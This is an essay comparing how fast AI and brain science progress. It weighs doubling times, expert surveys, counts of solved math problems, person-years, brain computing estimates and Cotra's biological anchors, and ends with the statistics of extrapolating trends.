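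Anyone who says that one field is faster therefore has to name a target in each. Fair targets are hard to choose, because there is no basis for treating a recording of a whole mouse brain and a year-long software task as equally ambitious. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observed in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most earlier forecasts had aimed at a general notion of machine intelligence, for which no metric of progress existed. METR's measure came later, but nobody knows what time horizon would amount to human-level intelligence, or whether any would.

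A field's speed relative to its own past also stays the same when the unit changes, because the same k multiplies both the old and new rates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, which suggested progress perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical average, or possibly a single jump when o3 came out.

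Dividing the old doubling time by the new one gives the speed-up in each field. METR's doubling time has fallen from 6.8 months in its original analysis to 3.6 months now, a speed-up of 1.9 times. For electrodes, the 2011 survey found a doubling time of 7.4 years. The blog xcorr's accelerating fit puts it at 3.6 years, a speed-up of 2.1 times, but Stevenson's updated figures of 6 to 7 years give a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.2 times. So it isn't clear that AI has sped up more than neural recording has.

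### Share of the distance covered

One way to include the target in the measure is to ask experts what share of the distance to it their field has covered. Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson asked people he met at conferences and private meetings how far their subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance that remained at the start of that period. He wanted them to use the subfield's definition from twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can define an area in which progress was excellent.

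Most of the answers were between 5 and 10 percent. Melanie Mitchell gave 5 percent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan gave 10 percent for knowledge representation, or storing facts in a form that a program can reason with. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had covered less than 1 percent but was accelerating. Claire Cardie gave 20 percent for language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level before the twenty years began.

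AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates such answers at a constant pace. An answer of 5 percent given in 2012 implies a total of 400 years, with 372 remaining in 2020. That is also the median for Hanson's survey.

AI Impacts had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and the median of the 107 usable answers was only 36 years. Much of the difference seems to come from who was asked. Hanson wanted people with at least twenty years' experience, which few of the 2016 respondents had.

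| Time in the subfield | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years (included in the row above) | 8 | 142 |

Acceleration explains part of the pattern. If a field's pace doubles every five years, someone who joined five years ago has seen an average pace about twice as fast as a colleague who joined twenty years ago. Their honest answers can therefore imply waiting times that differ by a factor of two. The gap in the table is sixfold, so much of it remains unexplained. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overestimate the progress they have seen, but eight veterans are too few to settle the question.

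Cardie's answer shows that the extrapolation can go badly wrong even when the estimate is reasonable. She gave it in 2013, and at a constant pace the other 80 percent would have taken until 2093, which looks far too late given today's language models. But if the distance covered had been doubling every five years, the remaining 80 percent would have taken only 2.3 doublings, or less than 12 years.

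A percentage also depends on the unit and the scale. The million neurons that researchers have recorded in a mouse are 1.4 percent of the neurons in its brain, but only 0.02 percent of the possible pairs. On a logarithmic scale from one neuron to the whole brain, the field has covered 76 percent of the distance, whether we count neurons or pairs. Hanson's respondents didn't say which kind of scale they had in mind, and I doubt many of them had thought about it.

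The closest Hanson came to surveying a neuroscientist was a reply from Timothy Meese, who studies the early stages of human vision. Meese estimated that his field had come about 5 percent of the way in twenty years, with a noticeable slowdown. His answer resembles a typical one from AI researchers, but "human level" can't be the goal of research on human vision. Meese must have had another goal in mind, perhaps a complete explanation, and Hanson's notes don't include it.

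A proper version would have to supply the goals. Specialists in brain mapping could estimate how far the field is from a proofread mouse connectome, and modellers could estimate how far it is from predicting a fish's brain activity as accurately as that activity's randomness allows. The organisers would need to specify the scale, match the neuroscientists and AI researchers by experience, and ask about the first and second halves of the period separately.

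Anyone using this method could also test it on a goal already reached. In 2014 the largest complete connectome was the roundworm's, which has 0.2 percent as many neurons as a fly's brain. The fly's map appeared in 2024. Few people extrapolating from 0.2 percent at a constant pace would have predicted a date close to that.

### Which discovery mattered more?

Experts may find it easier to say which of two discoveries is more important than to say how far away a goal is. In 2018 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen used such comparisons to study whether science was slowing down. According to their account, quoted in the blog Nanopolitan (2018), they asked 93 physicists to judge 1,370 pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They assigned each discovery to the decade in which it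 was made, even if the prize came much later. A decade's score was the chance that a discovery from it would be judged more important than one from another decade.

New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* reports that physicists in the study favored discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and rated later work lower. Chemists and life scientists preferred discoveries from the second half of the century to those from the first, but their ratings showed no clear trend within the second half. Neuroscience prizes fall under physiology or medicine, so the lack of a clear trend in the life scientists' ratings is the study's closest evidence on progress in brain science.

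If the line is flat, meaning judges see no difference between earlier and later prizewinning discoveries, the typical discovery has probably become less important, unless the prize committees choose badly. The number of scientists grew a great deal between 1950 and 1980, so the committees had more discoveries to choose from. If the pool doubles and the quality of a typical discovery stays the same, the best discovery in the larger pool should beat the best in the smaller one two times in three.

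The study's ratings stop at the end of the 1980s, so they don't cover the years in which most people now compare the two fields. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes the explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by then, which was too few to judge. Longer delays between discovery and prize make this problem worse. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of the papers behind a typical prize were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 the figure was close to 50 percent.

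Running the survey separately in AI and neuroscience would not put them on one scale either. Suppose each discovery i has an importance s_i, and judges prefer i to j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

The formula uses only differences in importance. Adding 5 to the importance of every AI discovery would not change any choice between two AI discoveries, so those choices can't show which field's discoveries were more important. Some judges therefore have to compare discoveries across the fields, such as by deciding whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matters more than the Neuropixels probe. Few people know both fields well enough to do this, and the answer depends on whether "important" means useful for building intelligent machines or for explaining brains.

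Some discoveries also belong to both fields. In 2024 John Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for an artificial neural network from 1982 that stores and recalls patterns. Neuroscientists have long used this network as a model of memory. I don't see a good rule for deciding which field should get the credit.

### Counting solved problems

Solved problems are easier to count than important discoveries. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and records when each of the top 100 was resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. That is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the previous one-year record of four and about 70 times the earlier average. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's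 internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

This is about as clear a jump as any measure of progress could show. Counting solved problems also has an advantage over using a doubling time, since a solved problem stays solved and nobody can square it to make the trend steeper. But people who count problems still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose papers mention one problem on a list 1,000 times and the other ten 100 times each. A system that solves those ten has solved 91 percent of the list if every problem counts equally, but 50 percent if problems are weighted by mentions.

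Mentions are a proxy for importance, and other rankings use different proxies. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs, much as Collison and Nielsen had physicists compare discoveries. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a smaller collection of problems, sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

The success rate depends heavily on which list of problems is counted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372. It fully solved about 234, which is 63 percent of the problems it made progress on and about 6 percent of those it tried.

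For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selecting for interest and difficulty among those still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models up to $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. The two tests used different models and budgets, but the selection of problems also matters, because a list of hard problems still open in August excludes any that AI had already solved.

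Adamczewski and Bloom also explain why announcements alone are poor evidence of a rate. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the failures, the number of attempts is unknown, and outsiders often don't know what the successes cost or how much people helped. A list fixed in advance, such as djbinder's top 100, supplies a known total but doesn't show the cost or the human help. At the recent pace, the list would also run out by the end of 2027, although the hardest problems will presumably take longer.

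Neuroscience would need its own list, and it is doubtful whether its problems are definite enough. Even in mathematics, Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of some that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On his site, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed.

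The next table tries the idea on five questions about brains.

| Question | What would settle it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How is an adult fly's brain wired? | A proofread map | Solved in 2024 |
| How is a whole mouse brain wired? | A proofread map | Open |
| How accurately can a model predict a fish's brain activity? | Reaching the limit set by randomness, which nobody knows | Partial progress |
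| Do adult humans grow new neurons in the hippocampus, an area involved in memory? | Yes or no, but laboratories disagree about how to detect them | Disputed |
| How does brain activity give rise to consciousness? | No agreed test | Open |

The questions about wiring would suit a list like djbinder's. The one about new neurons is precise, but nobody can settle it with a proof, so someone would have to decide when enough specialists agree. Outsiders ask the last question most, and it would rank high in any list weighted by discussion. A neuroscience list could therefore be well defined or representative of what people want to know, but probably not both. Most of the problems on it would also need new experiments, which more computing can't replace. OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of computing for each result, while imaging a mouse's brain takes months.

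The comparison is also mismatched because solved mathematical problems show what AI systems can do for mathematics, while the table covers what neuroscientists have learned about brains. A matching list for AI would contain open questions about AI itself, such as why a large network gives one answer and not another. Those questions are hardly better defined than the ones about brains.

### Progress per person and per dollar

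A field may progress quickly just because many people work in it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues tried to adjust for this in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by measuring research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. According to New Things Under the Sun, they found that computer chips, crops and healthcare all needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling every two years while the number of researchers grows tenfold, research productivity falls by 90 percent.

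Their method compares a field with its own past, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the result. The choice does matter when comparing AI with neuroscience, because counting pairs of neurons instead of neurons would double the measured productivity of everyone who records them. Multiplying the time to a target by the number of people working towards it avoids this problem and gives the person-years the target would take at the present rate.

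Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation in 2025, which is fewer than a single large AI company employs. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people produced the trend in optical recording and 50,000 produced the trend in time horizons. Recording a whole mouse brain in 12 years would take 6,000 person-years, and reaching a one-year time horizon in 22 months would take about 92,000. AI would reach its milestone much sooner, but brain science would look about 15 times more efficient in person-years.

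The head counts are the weak point. The estimate of 500 leaves out most neuroscientists and the engineers who make microscopes and chips, though emulation depends on all of them. A count of everyone in neuroscience would be too high, since most of them are not trying to build an emulation. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) suggests measuring research years adjusted for quality, which is sensible but would require agreement about whose years count for more. Head counts also omit AI systems, which now do some of the work in both fields, such as tracing neurons.

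More people also don't speed up a field in proportion. Douglas and Verstyuk model this with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a measure of productivity. The formula implies that research organisations should spend a share α of their revenue on equipment and the rest on staff, so Douglas and Verstyuk estimated α from American industry accounts and got about 0.20. At that value, if computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles only every ten years, which is close to the observed growth in papers and patents.

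If the same α held for brain emulation, a tenfold increase in staff with no extra equipment would multiply output by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. I wouldn't put much weight on that number, because recording neurons depends heavily on instruments, so equipment may matter more than in an average research organisation. The model also assumes that AI uses a constant share of the world's computing, which is doubtful for recent years. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, so that share has probably grown a lot.

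Spending is easier to total than the number of people involved. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to the Erdős problems cost at most about $10,000 each, counting its failures. These figures exclude the cost of developing the models. Mapping a neuron in a small animal costs about $100, but there is no way to say how many mapped neurons are worth one theorem, so these costs can't show which field gives better value.

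### How the verdict changes

The table applies each scale to the figures above. The person-years are calculated from invented staff numbers, and the two example targets were chosen only for convenience.

| Scale | AI | Brain science | Which looks faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the usual measures | 3.6 months (time horizon) | 7 years (neurons recorded with electrodes) | AI |
| Doubling time, with papers and patents for AI | 10 years | 7 years | Brain science |
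| Speed-up over the field's own past | 1.9 times | 1.1 to 2.1 times | Unclear |
| Time to an example target | 22 months | 12 years (optical) or 113 years (electrodes) | AI |
| Person-years to an example target | 92,000 | 6,000 (optical) | Brain science |
| Share of the distance covered in twenty years | Mostly 5 to 10 percent | 5 percent, from one person | Too little data |
| Paired comparisons of discoveries | No study | No trend in medicine, 1950 to 1990 | No verdict |
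| Most-discussed problems solved in six months | 32 of 100, in mathematics | No list | No verdict |

AI leads in the first row but not in the second, although nothing about either field has changed, so a doubling time without a target should not persuade anyone. The rows for time and person-years differ for a better reason, because they are useful for different questions. Time to target is the right measure for someone who wants to know which technology will arrive first. Person-years are more useful to a funder deciding where another hundred researchers would make the most difference, but the funder would need real staff numbers, which nobody has collected for both fields using the same definition.

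## Computing power as a shared unit for brains and machines

Brains and computers both process information, so forecasters have tried comparing them by how much computing they do. The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. If a machine performing 10^15 FLOP per second could do what a brain does, a forecaster could use the trend in computer prices to estimate when such a machine will be affordable. Since the 1980s, people have used roughly this method to predict when AI would arrive.

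### Scaling up from the eye

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. He treated the retina's job as detecting edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

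Moravec expected machines of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and the prediction has held up well. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP per second. If prices halve every two and a half years, the same power should cost $1,000 in about 2028.

His predicted dates for human-level AI changed more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that he predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040.

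Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest part of the calculation. By Moravec's count, the retina has 100 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's total, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given 10^12, a hundredth of his estimate. But he thought computer performance was doubling every year by the late 1990s, and at that pace a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by less than seven years.

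A more serious problem is that hardware does nothing without software. In a debate between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whether the argument implied that AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else got fired. Moravec maintained that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". Later developments supported him more than one might expect, since many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them.

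### Four ways to rate a brain

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

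| Method | How it works | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the signals that a model of the brain must reproduce | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, using Moravec's retina figure | Scale up from a part that computers can imitate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, using neural networks that predict retinal cells | The same | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, using image recognition | Scale up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
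| Limit | Ask how much an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information around | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought each neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. These figures give 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives the range in the table. Allowing 100 to a million FLOP per second to calculate when each of the 10^11 neurons fires gives the same range. He guessed that learning and the brain's other chemical signals would not add much to the total.

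The retina estimates differ by several orders of magnitude because Moravec left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light. The networks capture more of this, but may use far more computing power than the task requires. The energy limit could also be wrong, because it is based on the minimum energy needed to erase information, and a brain need not erase information the way a computer chip does.

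*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10^21. Carlsmith acknowledges that neuroscience does little to constrain these numbers. With so little data, experts' answers depended largely on their starting points. Some started from simple models and wanted evidence for adding detail, while others started from the full complexity of a cell and wanted evidence for leaving anything out.

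### Why a copy needs more

Carlsmith's figures are for the computing power needed to do what a brain does. Emulating a brain, or copying how it works, takes much more. Ray Kurzweil drew this distinction in 2005, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). He thought 10^16 calculations per second would reproduce the function of every brain region, but that an emulation would need 10^19, because modeling each of the 10^16 synaptic events per second would take about a thousand calculations.

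Recent estimates for a detailed copy are similar. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because the 2008 roadmap's figures for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30. The more realistic of their two scenarios divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and requires about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

The gap is even larger for a fly. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates 10^9 FLOP per second for a fruit fly's brain if each neuron only adds up its inputs, and 1.2 × 10^15, more than a million times as much, if a model with the same number of neurons includes the processing inside each one.

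Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor in a games chip. A program that imitates the chip only has to carry out its instructions, such as adding two numbers. Both can run the same games, but simulating the transistors takes far more computing. A brain may likewise contain much machinery that keeps cells alive or does a simple job in a roundabout way, and a copy has to include it until somebody shows that it can be left out.

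Matching a brain's abilities takes no more computing power than copying the brain, because a working copy could do everything the original does. Copying may take far more, so a claim that computers have "reached" the brain depends on which is meant. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip designer Broadcom shipped AI processors equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 of the low-precision operations used in AI each second, so by Carlsmith's best guess the shipment was enough to match two million brains. A detailed emulation of one brain would probably need the chip's slower, more precise arithmetic, and about 200,000 H100s. The same shipment could then run about ten emulations, if it had enough memory and the software existed.

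### From running to training

An emulation would get its settings from a scan, but an AI system has to learn them, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image recognition network that took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and a billion times as many to train.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built a forecast around training in 2020. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her reasoning, which is a chain of five premises:

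1. The brain's computing power indicates how much a transformative model needs while running.
2. That figure, together with the amount of experience the model needs, determines the computing required for training.
3. The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
4. Spending on the largest training runs rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output.
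5. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.

The second premise was the hardest to pin down, so Cotra used six "biological anchors", each a different guess about what corresponds to training a brain.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a person growing up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
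| Short horizon | Feedback on a change takes up to about 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

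The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. Here, "horizon" means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes finished systems.

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years (about a billion seconds). Cotra's lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher. She reasoned that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that a lower figure would have implied that existing systems were quite likely already transformative.

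Her model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### How the premises fared

Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, compared the model with what had actually happened. He thinks its basic picture was right, since AI has improved largely because developers used more computing and used it more efficiently. But he thinks a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. The measurements below come from his article, Cotra's corrections in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), and *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of a related model by Tom Davidson.

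| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 10^17 | Nearly 10 times higher |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest runs | Fast until 2025, then 1.41 times | About 2.5 times, on data to early 2025 |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3 times | About 3 times |

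Cotra was close on prices, and Alexander thinks she was close on spending too. Her largest error by far was on algorithmic progress. Efficiency grows less than fivefold in six years at 1.3 times a year, but more than 700-fold at 3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model. The rate in her source was already less than half the true rate on a logarithmic scale, and her adjustment halved it again. Later research found that efficiency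 improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier was easy by 2020.

The largest training run in 2020, for GPT-3, used about 10^23 FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor was about 3 × 10^11 times as large. If the product of computing and efficiency grows by a factor G each year, closing that gap takes log(3 × 10^11) ÷ log G years.

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Gap closes in about | Effect of a tenfold error in the requirement |
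|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Cotra's long-run assumptions multiplied together | 2049 | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 times | Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 2041 | 1.8 years |
| 5.6 times | Cotra's long-run assumptions with only algorithms corrected | 2035 | 1.3 years |
| 10.7 times | Alexander's figure for actual growth | 2031 | 1 year |

These dates assume steady growth, which Cotra did not, but they show how one wrong input could put her forecast off by well over a decade. They also show that the brain estimate matters less when growth is fast. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude, which would take ten years to cover at the slowest growth rate in the table and only four at the fastest.

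Alexander reports that putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model moves its date for human-level AI to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* attributes only part of the change to faster growth, which alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research, which lowered the estimated computing needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That judgement has little to do with brains or the price of chips, and its author says it is hard to base on evidence.

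The premises about the brain and the anchors remain mostly untested. Growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs passed the equivalent of 10^28 FLOP in about 2025. AI has since done remarkable things but not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor looks somewhat low. Alexander also rules out the shortest horizons because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon with METR's. Developers have trained models largely to predict the next token, which gives feedback almost at once, and these models can complete tasks lasting many hours. If anything, that favours the short-horizon anchor, which Cotra had moved towards by 2022, when her median was 2040.

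### Does the number constrain the date?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, calling it "the trick that never works". In his view, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when people will build AI. He made an analogy with power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have predicted that AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

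Cotra did include a conversion factor, estimating that the machine learning of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. But *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, relays a criticism from the reader David Schneider-Joseph that she based the factor on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become about 3.5 billion times more efficient in twenty years, so the same factor can't be right for dates twenty years apart. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the model depends on the conversion factor as much as on the brain estimate, and more neuroscience would not supply it.

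Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still defended the method. His reply, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI, so the date when that becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and someone may find a cheaper way sooner. This is a sensible use of the anchors, but Cotra also published probabilities for particular years, and a forecaster who treats 2050 as a rough latest date should assign well over 8 percent probability to the years before 2030.

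Yudkowsky expected AI sooner. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) mentions that he had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander now thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that the new methods have not appeared, because progress has come mostly from more computing power and steadily better algorithms.

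*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the extra computing reasoning models use while answering is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replies that thinking for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long. The criticism that counting only training computing missed an important source of progress seems right. But people can still count the extra computing in FLOP, so this is more a problem for Cotra's forecast than for FLOP as a unit.

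The same post objects to averaging the anchors. More than 90 percent of the computing in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, and the post argues that a method that produces such a number should not be trusted for the other anchors. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. This shows that including the extremes did little harm, but it gives no independent reason to believe the middle anchor.

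Forecasters have since found a way to estimate the computing power AI requires without comparing it to the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits Moravec and Kurzweil with a surprisingly good record compared with their contemporaries, but estimates the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project considers this better evidence than any comparison with the brain, and has kept time horizons in its 2026 revision.

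### Bounds without understanding

Computing power allows rough bounds that apply to both brains and machines, which neuron counts and benchmark scores do not. It can be used to compare a worm, a fly, a person and a data centre, and to rule out a claim that a laptop is running a detailed human emulation. But machines also need other resources, such as memory. Carlsmith mentions a researcher whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

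Computing power cannot measure progress in understanding brains. The Fudan simulation relied on guesses for its wiring, and twice as many processors would not have made those guesses any better. Advances in neuroscience could also move the estimate of the brain's computing power in either direction. It would rise if neuroscientists found that the branches of each neuron do complicated calculations of their own, and fall if they found that thousands of neurons mostly duplicate one another's work.

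The width of the range of estimates might be a better measure. The 2008 roadmap left fifteen orders of magnitude between its lowest and highest figures for emulation, and discovering which details matter would narrow that gap. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm suggested to Carlsmith that once researchers have a working simulation of even a simple nervous system, they can remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the simulation stops behaving like the animal.

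## Extrapolating a trend to a date

Moravec and Cotra got their dates in much the same way. Each chose a quantity that had been growing steadily, decided what value it would have to reach, and calculated when it would get there. People do the same with neuron counts, mapping costs and METR's time horizons. The wait is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. This arithmetic is simple, so disputes about the date are nearly always about its inputs.

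### Four premises

Anyone who turns a trend into a date relies on four premises:

1. The measure tracks the goal.
2. The rate will persist.
3. The target value is known.
4. Nothing else is the bottleneck.

Neural recording gives reasons to doubt all of them. Stevenson and Kording, who found that the number of neurons recorded at once doubled every seven years, also tried to predict when a neuron would fire from the activity of the others in the same recording, as Musacchio explains. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same small amount. If the number of neurons recorded grew exponentially, accuracy would therefore grow only linearly. Models that treated each neuron separately gained nothing from larger recordings.

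The target is uncertain because nobody knows what share of a brain's neurons researchers need to record. If a tenth were enough, the target would be 3.3 doublings closer. Researchers would then reach it 23 years sooner if each doubling takes seven years, but less than seven years sooner if each takes two.

A chart of neuron counts doesn't show other bottlenecks. Researchers can record a million neurons in a mouse but not all 302 in a crawling worm, because the worm's movement makes recording difficult. Kording expected the bottleneck to move from obtaining data to interpreting it, and the chart would not show that change either.

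If the target or the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, however distant the date is. The same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait, so the rate matters most for distant goals. Statisticians have studied the assumption that the rate will persist more than the other assumptions.

### From a straight line to a random walk

The usual way to fit a trend is to take logarithms and draw a straight line. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the measure in year t, the model is

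y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

where μ is the average yearly change and e_t is the scatter around the line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by μ.

This model assumes that scatter around the trend line is temporary, so a year far above the line has no effect on the next, which should fall back towards the line. That is a strange assumption for technology, where advances usually last. For example, when Neuropixels probes raised the number of neurons a laboratory could record, laboratories did not return to the old electrodes a year later.

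Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year's value is the previous year's value plus the drift μ and a random shock n_t with variance σ². The shocks are permanent, so they accumulate.

To forecast τ years ahead, they average the yearly changes over the past m years, multiply by τ and add the result to today's value. Part of the error comes from future shocks. There are τ of them, and if they are independent, their variances add up to τσ². The rest comes from the estimate of the drift, because past shocks affected that too. An average of m shocks has variance σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ². Together they give

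forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of data, the variance of a forecast is 7.5σ² at five years ahead and 60σ² at twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it nearly triples, from 2.7σ to 7.7σ.

The two terms are equal when τ equals m, that is, when the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past. In longer forecasts, not knowing the true rate is the larger source of error. As a rough rule, the forecast on any trend chart is therefore suspect if its dotted line is longer than the solid line showing past data.

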